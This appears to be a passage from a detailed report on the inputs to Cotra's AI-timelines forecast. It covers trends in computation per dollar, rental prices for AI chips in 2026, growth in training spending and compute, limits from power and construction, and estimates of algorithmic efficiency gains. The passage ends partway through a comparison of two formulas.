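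The newest estimate is faster again. Epoch AI calculated how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025. After inflation, this grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a doubling time of 1.7 years. The sample has only 24 chips, but Epoch AI weights them by what buyers spent on them, so chips that sold little barely affect the result. It also multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits shows no improvement. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November, gives the same figure.

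The record covers only twelve quarters, and the improvement was uneven. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A trend fitted to data ending in mid-2024 would have suggested that hardware was barely improving. However, a longer comparison gives some support for the faster rate. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's 2025 GB300 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as its 2016 P100 did, which also implies a doubling about every 1.7 years.

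| Measurement | Hardware | What a dollar buys | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 | Mainly CPUs (general-purpose processors) | Instructions per second | 1.6 |
| AI Impacts, 2019 | Cheapest GPUs on sale | 32-bit FLOP/s | 3.7 |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.5 |
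| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit FLOP/s | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Operations per second × bits | 1.7 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to forecasting training costs because they describe the chips and formats that developers use. Cotra's assumption of 2.5 years closely matches the 32-bit record but is somewhat slower than the trend for AI hardware.

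### Why Cotra chose 2.5 years

Cotra chose a rate between those of two historical periods. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, she estimates that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every one to two years until the mid-2000s and every three to four years between 2008 and 2018. She thought the recent trend was probably the better guide, since it seemed to reflect diminishing returns. But the older trend had lasted much longer and had continued through several changes of technology, so she thought it wrong to project ten slow years over the rest of the century. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she also saw signs of a recovery. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 was a big advance on its predecessor, the V100, and designing chips specially for deep learning seemed likely to bring a one-off gain over the following five to ten years.

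She backed this up with a list of possible improvements over about 20 years, which *Transformative AI and Compute* sets out:

- more efficient transistors, a factor of 3
- designs specialised for deep learning, with narrower formats and faster links between chips, a factor of 6
- research costs spread over more years as chips improve more slowly, a factor of 2
- purchase prices spread over a longer working life for the same reason, a factor of 2
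- economies of scale and finer optimisation, a factor of 2.

Multiplied together, these give a 144-fold improvement. The last three depend mainly on chips becoming cheaper to make and own, so the price of computation could keep falling for a while after engineers run out of ways to make chips faster. A 144-fold improvement over 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the rate Cotra used, which would give a 256-fold improvement.

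The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar has less evidence behind it, and it also matters less. At a steady 2.5-year doubling time, a dollar would buy about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 2050, more than three orders of magnitude below the ceiling, and would not buy 10²⁴ FLOP until 2078. The model's slowdown therefore mainly affects the second half of the century.

Cotra considered her hardware numbers the least robust in her report, especially those for after 2040. She warned that they were the most likely to be "knowably mistaken", meaning that someone with the right expertise could already have told her they were wrong. Critics mostly thought she was too optimistic. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argued that the price of computation would take longer than 2.5 years to halve, as Hobbhahn did at first.

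The first big error found in Cotra's forecast was a starting value that underestimated how much computation a dollar buys. Hadshar lists three corrections that Cotra made in 2022. Her reference chip had been the V100, although the A100 was already two to three times as powerful. She had used public rental prices, but large companies pay two to three times less. She had also assumed that training achieves a third of peak speed, but by 2022 it achieved about half. Together, these corrections multiply the computation a dollar buys by between 6 and 13.5. Her figure for 2025 rose almost tenfold, from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, while her halving time for the price of computation stayed at 2.5 years.

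In the worked example that gave a date of 2041, the gap closes by 0.39 OOM a year, so the correction alone would bring the date forward by about two and a half years.

### How much further chips can improve

The largest AI chips are already close to a hard size limit, because the machines that print circuits on silicon can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time. Starting with Blackwell in 2024, Nvidia has got round this limit by joining several pieces of silicon into one processor. This doesn't make silicon any cheaper per square millimetre, although smaller pieces do have fewer defects. Transistor counts on AI chips have been doubling only every 2.9 years, so much of the chips' improvement has come from design.

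A second obstacle is memory, because a processor can't work on data that hasn't arrived. Epoch AI found that the speed at which AI chips exchange data with their memory doubles about every four years, while their arithmetic speed doubles every 2.3 years. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. The gap is wider per dollar, since Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory speed per dollar grows by only 7.8% a year and so takes about nine years to double. Most of the halving times above depend on peak arithmetic speed, so they exaggerate progress for any training run that spends much of its time waiting for data.

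Electricity costs set a third limit, which provides a rough check on Cotra's ceiling. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ joules. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so even if the chip were free and always ran at its peak, a dollar of electricity would pay for about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Chips would have to become 20,000 times as efficient to reach Cotra's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. The energy efficiency of AI chips has been doubling every three years, according to Epoch AI. If that trend holds, a 20,000-fold gain would take about 43 years, which is well before 2100.

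The laws of physics also allow this. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. At the ceiling, each operation could use 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, enough to erase roughly 12,000 bits. Engineers may still be unable to build anything like that from silicon.

Throughout the history of computing, new technologies have kept the price of computation falling when older ones reached their limits. Mechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, single transistors and, about half a century ago, integrated circuits. Cotra named four possible successors: chips with many stacked layers of circuits, optical computers that calculate with light, quantum computers, and reversible computers, which avoid erasing information and so could in principle beat Landauer's limit. Much of the disagreement about later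 decades is over whether one of these will work at scale. Hadshar compared Cotra's predictions with those of superforecasters, who expected the price to halve every 4.1 years. Their doubts about such technologies explain most of the long-run difference between the two forecasts.

More specialised chips could bring large gains sooner. Bitcoin miners switched years ago from general-purpose chips to circuits that can only mine, which *Transformative AI and Compute* describes as orders of magnitude more efficient. AI has no single fixed calculation to build into a circuit, so developers would first have to commit to one kind of model. Google's TPUs, which are designed for neural networks, are partly specialised.

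### Rents rose in 2026

A chip normally loses value as better ones appear. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that until late 2025, most observers expected rents for the H100 and the similar H200 to fall considerably once Blackwell chips were plentiful. But demand held up, and rents rose during 2026.

The increase investors quoted most came from an autumn blog post by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used figures from the price tracker Ornn Data. According to Asianet Newsable, the post showed that rental prices had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 160% for the H200. A Russian report on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives increases of 54% for the H100, 111% for the B200 and 143% for the H200, also since January.

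The higher H100 figure probably comes from mixing up two measures. Andreessen Horowitz also compared actual rents with a line that assumes each chip loses value evenly over six years, and found rents 9% to 143% above it. The lowest and highest figures in the Russian report are the same two numbers. This explanation fits the H100, because the line would have fallen by an eighth after nine months, so a 35% rise would put the rent 54% above it (1.35 / 0.875 = 1.54). It doesn't fit the H200, because a 160% rise can't leave the rent only 143% above a line that has been falling since January. Different dates or averaging methods may explain that discrepancy, but 35% is the safer figure for the H100.

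Other data also show H100 rental prices rising, but by different amounts. According to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), Silicon Data, another price tracker, put the price at just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by August. Silicon Data put the B200's rise at no more than about 17%, far below Ornn's figure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of completed rentals, weighted toward larger deals, stood at $2.74 on 16 October, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

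The size of the increase also depends on the starting date. H100 and B200 rents first fell to about 23% below their January level, and H100 rents began rising only in May, so an increase measured from the spring low would be much larger. Resale prices moved differently from rents. Barkr's (2026) index of second-hand GPU prices reached its highest value in March, 18% above its July 2024 level, after rents had been falling.

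### The price a forecast needs

The purchase price of an H100 that has been running since 2023 is already fixed, so if its rent rises by a third, the increase is a scarcity premium. Demand has outgrown the stock of chips, and customers are bidding against one another. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* describes the opposite case, in which new chips do so much more work per watt that an old one no longer earns enough to cover its electricity and cooling, and its value drops towards zero. The H100 could go from one case to the other without any change in the cost of making a chip.

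Some of the upward pressure on prices in 2026 came from manufacturing. Blockworks' *Friday Charts* reported that the price of DRAM, the type of memory that AI chips depend on, had risen tenfold in a year, which makes new chips more expensive to build. This increase may also be a scarcity premium, in this case on memory, and if so it would shrink as memory makers add factories.

The purchase price of a new chip is considerably higher than its production cost. Epoch AI prices Google's TPU v6e at roughly what Google pays to have it made, and finds that it delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, whose price includes Nvidia's profit. Design differences explain some of that gap. But if competition reduced Nvidia's margins, computation could become much cheaper within a few years without any technical progress, and a trend fitted to those years would be too steep.

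A forecast that reaches to 2040 or 2050 needs the cost of producing computation plus an ordinary profit, because a chip shortage gives manufacturers the reason and the money to build more factories. Unusually high profits in a single year should hardly affect the halving time it assumes for the price of computation. A forecast for the next two or three years needs the price developers will face, including the premium caused by a shortage. This premium also applies to companies that own their chips, since a company that trains a model on its own H100s gives up the rent it could have charged for them.

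How long the premium lasts matters more than its size. A 35% rise in rent is 0.13 OOM, which would delay the 2041 date in the worked example by about four months. If shortages kept the price of computation flat for five years, instead of letting it fall by 0.12 OOM a year, the date would slip by about a year and a half.

A long shortage would also expose a weakness in Cotra's model, which gives prices and budgets separate trends, as though developers could spend ten times as much without affecting the price of computation. When factories can't keep up with demand, extra spending partly raises prices, so a doubled budget buys less than twice the computation.

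## How fast spending on training grows, and what could slow it

A dollar buys about 50% more computation each year by the fastest recent estimate, but the computation used in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year. Most of that growth therefore comes from higher spending, which includes the cost of running chips for longer.

### Cotra's spending path

Cotra estimated the cost of the largest training run in 2025 and in 2040, then calculated the growth rate between them. Her 2025 estimate was $1 billion, which would require budgets to double about every six months from 2020. According to Hadshar, Cotra thought this was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. She expected several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on runs likely to produce good research but little revenue. In 2022, after technology shares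 had fallen, she thought a $1 billion run by 2025 was slightly less likely.

For 2040, Cotra considered how much a company could raise if it had a chance of training a transformative model. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and their market values were about ten times that. She guessed that such a company could borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion. The money would also have to cover salaries, data and smaller experiments, and she expected the whole project to cost two to ten times as much as the computation for its final run. That left about $100 billion for the run.

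Spending that grows from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years doubles every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years in her report and used two and a half in later versions, which lowers the projected cost of a training run in 2040 from about $180 billion to $64 billion.

Cotra capped spending on computation for a single run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a ceiling she based on government megaprojects. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP, spread over five years. The Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. By Cotra's ratio of project cost to run cost, the whole project would cost 2% to 10% of a year's GDP. The low end falls between the two megaprojects, but the high end is nearly three times the cost of Apollo.

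The superforecasters in Hadshar's comparison expected far less spending. Their median forecast was $35 million for the largest run by the end of 2024, with spending doubling every 8.4 years after that, which implies about $300 million in 2050. Many of them applied a modest multiplier to the cost of recent runs, which seemed to be staying near $10 million, whereas Cotra had started from what companies could afford. Training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 2024 probably cost more than the superforecasters' figure for 2050.

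### Four to five times a year

In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months, or growing more than tenfold a year. That growth would have become too expensive to sustain. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes a 2018 calculation by Ryan Carey, who extrapolated the spending behind the trend and found that it would reach 1% of US GDP within 3.5 to 10 years.

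Later estimates, which draw on many more models, are much lower. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% confidence interval 3.7 to 4.6). Among models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out, growth slowed to a factor of 4.2 a year after about 2018. That figure drops to 3.3 if the sample includes two versions of DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. One possible explanation for the slowdown, in which Epoch AI isn't confident, is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed dedicated clusters of chips.

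Training compute for language models grew faster still, at 9.5 times a year from mid-2017, but much of that growth was catching up with the largest models in other fields. After they caught up in about 2020, the rate fell to roughly 5 times a year. As a check, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and projected growth of 4 to 5 times a year. This gave 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and Epoch AI's separate estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By November 2026, Epoch AI put growth among frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months.

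Epoch AI also split the growth since 2018 into its physical parts.

| Component | Yearly factor | 10th–90th percentile | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.7 | 1.5–1.9 | 0.23 |
| Length of the run | 1.5 | 1.4–1.7 | 0.18 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.4 | 1.4–1.5 | 0.15 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.2 | 3.7–4.6 | 0.62 |

The growth rates of the three components multiply to only 3.6, mainly because many models lack a figure for at least one component. Among models with all three figures, the product grows by a factor of 4.3 a year, close to the direct measurement.

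The same growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49, which multiply to 5.2. Spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Spending in this split already includes the effect of run length, because renting the same chips for twice as long costs twice as much. If spending means the purchase price of the cluster, run length has to be counted separately, because a longer run adds computation without raising that price.

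### How long a run should last

Runs can't keep getting longer. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start now, or wait and start with better chips and methods. If a run lasts T years and uses whatever was available at the start, its effective compute is proportional to

T × e^(−rT),

where r is the combined rate at which chips and algorithms improve. This is largest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves 1.35 times a year and algorithms 3 times, so r = ln(1.35 × 3) = 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Faster algorithmic progress shortens it. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best length would be under six months.

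Since 2020, the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year. If that trend continues, it will reach the limit around May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). Without longer runs, training compute that grew 5 times a year would have grown only about 3.6 times. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, which would mean building clusters faster or spreading a run across several sites.

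### A company's bill and its largest run

Companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, and their total spending on computation is a poor substitute because even the largest run can be a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour, which give a total of roughly $400 million. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and training and most of the rest to running models for users, so its largest run was about 6% of the total.

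A forecaster who used the $7 billion as the cost of the largest run would overstate that cost by 1.2 orders of magnitude. In the worked example that gave a date of 2041, this error would make the date about three years earlier.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they went public. The final runs of all released models made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. OpenAI's share is at the edge of the range that Cotra assumed, even though her project costs also included salaries and data.

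A company's spending on compute can rise while its largest training run shrinks. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less computation in its final run than GPT-4.5 did, while OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Developers can also enlarge a single run without raising more money. If OpenAI had put half of the 2024 amount into one run, its largest run would have been almost nine times as large. Cotra's "willingness to spend" is meant to include this possibility, because it concerns what a developer would pay for a run that it expected to be transformative.

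AI companies' total spending on compute has kept rising steeply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. A training run that took the same share of OpenAI's compute spending as GPT-4.5 did would cost about $3 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

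### Why the money runs short

If the largest training run cost $400 million in 2024 and the cost kept growing 3.5 times a year, it would reach 1% of US GDP around the end of 2029. On Cotra's path, it would reach that share in about 2042.

The AI industry is already spending on the scale of a megaproject. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for 2026. Some of this money pays for future capacity and upkeep, and even record spending wasn't buying enough computation to meet demand. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, or about 3% of US GDP, compared with an average of 0.9% a year for the Apollo program at its peak.

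Leading developers have grown faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together hold 20% of the world's total. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, they hold 40% after about two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Continuing to quadruple each year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

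An earlier supply forecast has the same weakness. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, draw on a projection in which the computation available for AI grows 3.4 times a year. More chips contribute a factor of 1.35, better chips 1.65 and a rising share of chips used for AI 1.5. That share can't rise indefinitely, and without it growth is only 2.2 times a year. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown slightly faster than that, about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If growth in the compute used for the largest training runs slowed to that pace, it would be 0.4 OOM a year instead of 0.7, the kind of slowdown that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker build into their forecast.

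Investors may keep funding the rising cost of training for a while. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop growth. Physical supply may limit growth sooner.

### Power, packaging and construction

The energy efficiency of AI chips doubles only about every three years, so most additional computing capacity needs additional electricity. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI reports that the company expects to reach at least 10 gigawatts in 2027. A gigawatt could power roughly a million American homes.

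Human Progress quotes an analysis of more than 500 AI supercomputers, which found that the power needs and hardware costs of the leading systems had doubled every year since 2019. If that continued, the largest system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Chip production is also limited. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside its processor, and a step called advanced packaging joins them into one unit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified packaging and this memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, ahead of the processors. While such shortages last, part of any extra spending goes toward higher GPU rental prices.

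Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have already settled much of the capacity they will have in 2028. The largest known site in November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, computing power at the largest site would grow a little over twofold a year, although a developer can also spread a training run over several sites.

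Government backing could raise some of these limits. Epoch AI examined a hypothetical US project that would pool private chips and spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks. It concluded that the project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, even with the limits on power. The estimate assumes political support and ample investment. Because construction would take two years, a project that began in December 2026 would probably miss that date.

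### Choosing to wait

Developers may also hold back when they have the money and the chips, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Cotra's model has no term for such a choice because it estimates the first year in which somebody could afford the run. A short delay would hardly change a distant date if the developer later caught up with its old spending path, but a lasting setback would matter more. In the worked example, holding budgets flat for one year and then resuming the old growth rate would leave spending 0.15 OOM below the old path and move the date back by about five months. The date moves by less than the year-long freeze because chips and algorithms would keep improving.

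## How fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed

Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed for a transformative model every 2 to 3.5 years. Most later studies of language models find that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves in under a year. That difference can move a forecast by many years. But these studies rely on limited data, and part of what they measure may be a side effect of larger training runs.

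### Matching an old model for less

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers fix a level of performance, find the least computation that reaches it in each year, and fit a trend. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image recognition. The target was the score of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the FLOP each one used to match that score. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half the computation. On the fitted trend, the computation needed halved every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold efficiency gain per year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over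 the same period as the 44-fold one.

Small training choices affected the measured gain. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how strongly a network adjusts at each step, which often raised a newer network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Progress was faster on other tasks. The computation needed fell 61-fold in three years for matching an early neural translation system and eightfold in one year for reaching a particular level of play at Go, though a single research group made the gains in Go.

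### How Cotra chose a slower rate

This study was Cotra's main source. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her warning that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on the other three. She also cited software for solving a standard set of optimisation problems. The software's running time on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for 21 years. Her other source was a 2013 survey of six fields by Katja Grace. Cotra did not examine it in detail but relied on Paul Christiano's reading that it implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

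Cotra then lengthened these halving times for two reasons. First, researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody can test whether a change reduces the computation a transformative model needs, because no such model exists. Any reductions would have to carry over from other systems. Second, a transformative model may need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement, before the total computation it needs halves. Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment" in how much to adjust and expected some readers to adjust the other way.

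Hernandez and Brown noted that their method measures progress only after somebody has reached the target, so it misses the progress that made the target reachable. They guessed that scaling up DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system until it matched AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. This limitation applies directly to a transformative model, since nobody has built one. Cotra allowed for breakthroughs separately, but only by a small amount, by lowering the weight on "none of these" over the century.

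### Later studies found faster progress

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, replaced the single target with a statistical model of many published image-recognition results. It predicts a network's accuracy from its training compute, its training data and the year it appeared. The rate of progress is the benefit of one extra year divided by the benefit of extra compute. The fitted values were 0.159 and 0.154, which give a halving time of

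0.693 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years,

or about eight months. Refitting the model to resampled data gave an average of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25.

Erdil and Besiroglu also showed that the older method's result depends heavily on the accuracy target. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84%, and only 0.67 months for 88%, which was close to the best result at the time. With a hard target, nearly all the improvement looks algorithmic, because an early network might need almost unlimited computation to match a recent one. This effect can't fully explain Cotra's low rate, although Astral Codex Ten attributes the rate to AlexNet's score being an easy target. AlexNet's accuracy was about 63% on the stricter measure that Erdil and Besiroglu used, and even at 60% their halving time was half of Hernandez and Brown's. Erdil and Besiroglu suspected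 that the re-created AlexNet had benefited from modern software, which would make later networks look like less of an improvement.

For language models, the most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who analysed about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let every parameter and every token count for more as time passed:

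L = A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. The formula leaves out the floor E, which the data were not enough to estimate reliably. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so algorithmic progress raises effective compute at the rate a + b. In the preferred model, chosen from about 90 versions, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, which forecasters usually round to 3.

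Language benchmarks tend to wear out within a year or two, as models approach full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the return on compute and b the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each trained with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 a year. The answer depends heavily on k, however. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

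*The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's 2026 review of the evidence, gives a best guess that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The estimate covers all stages of training, including the later ones that most studies leave out.

| Estimate | Level of performance | Yearly factor | Halving time (months) |
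|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, 2020 | A transformative model | 1.2–1.4 | 24–42 |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 | 16 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Accuracy on images | 2.5 | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6 | 4.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Language models, all stages of training | 10 | 3.6 |

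The studies differ in what they count as well as in the years they cover, so their rising figures don't prove that progress has sped up. Some trends are also estimated from only a few models, because developers often keep training compute secret. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million.

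Larger datasets would not fix every problem. The 2024 language-model study assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. But Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much training data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes gains from the methods to the data and underestimates progress. If good methods let a developer use less data, the fit overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

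Experiments that keep the methods fixed hint at the size of the error. They put β, the exponent for data, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Ho and colleagues calculate the rate of progress by dividing the yearly fall in loss by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the estimated rate nine times too fast. Correcting their whole estimate for this would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, which is longer than any Cotra assumed. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the size of the models in their dataset.

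### Two changes that matter more at larger scale

Language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, assuming the computation they needed halved every 8 months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues looked for the changes that produced this gain.

They started with small networks, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more computation training then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as one with none, so the gains overlap. They then multiplied the 7.9 by published estimates for three things they had not tested: better data (a factor of 3), better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6), and mixture-of-experts designs (2),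 which use only part of the network for each token. This raised the total to about 76, still 290 times too small.

The missing gain could come from changes that help large models more than small ones. The main candidate is the replacement of the LSTM (long short-term memory network) by the transformer in about 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. A transformer compares the tokens in a passage with one another directly. Gundlach's team trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each:

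transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Here C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss no model can avoid. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of that minimum, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Setting the two losses equal shows that this ratio grows as C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute and 0.39 is 0.093/0.067 − 1. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies the ratio by about 2.4.

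The other change is the switch from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's recipe for dividing compute between parameters and data. By the team's formula, the switch makes almost no difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model, and by a factor of about 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP.

At the 2023 scale, moving from the LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's recipe makes training 352 times as efficient. Switching to Chinchilla's recipe multiplies efficiency by a further 3.7, and all other changes multiply it by 2.6. Together they make training about 3,360 times as efficient, an average improvement of 2.1 times per year. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total improvement in logarithmic terms.

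These figures are extrapolated from experiments that used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP each, at least four orders of magnitude below the scale of 2023. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two changes would still account for most of the total. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's recipe before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

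Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute most efficiency gains to the cumulative effect of many incremental changes. Experiments at larger scales could help resolve this disagreement, but Epoch AI says Gundlach's team had limited computing power.

### Why a single multiplier can mislead

Suppose researchers had invented nothing after the transformer, and developers had only trained larger transformers, using 4.1 times as much compute each year. These models would show no efficiency gain compared with an ordinary transformer, but compared with an LSTM they would seem to gain efficiency by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or about 1.7, every year. Gundlach and colleagues report a similar rate, 63% a year, for a series of transformers with one fixed design.

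The apparent rate also depends on how fast training runs grow. If compute had grown by a factor of only 2.2 a year, the gain over the LSTM would have been a factor of about 1.4 a year. If runs had stopped growing, there would have been no gain.

Forecasts that use effective compute usually assume that algorithmic gains grow independently of training compute. This assumption may cause little error while training runs keep growing at their past pace, because the past algorithmic trend already includes the effect of growing scale. Once spending slows, these forecasts still include algorithmic gains that may depend on larger runs. Cotra's model has this weakness because it gives algorithms and spending separate trends.

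*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two simple formulas, in which A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

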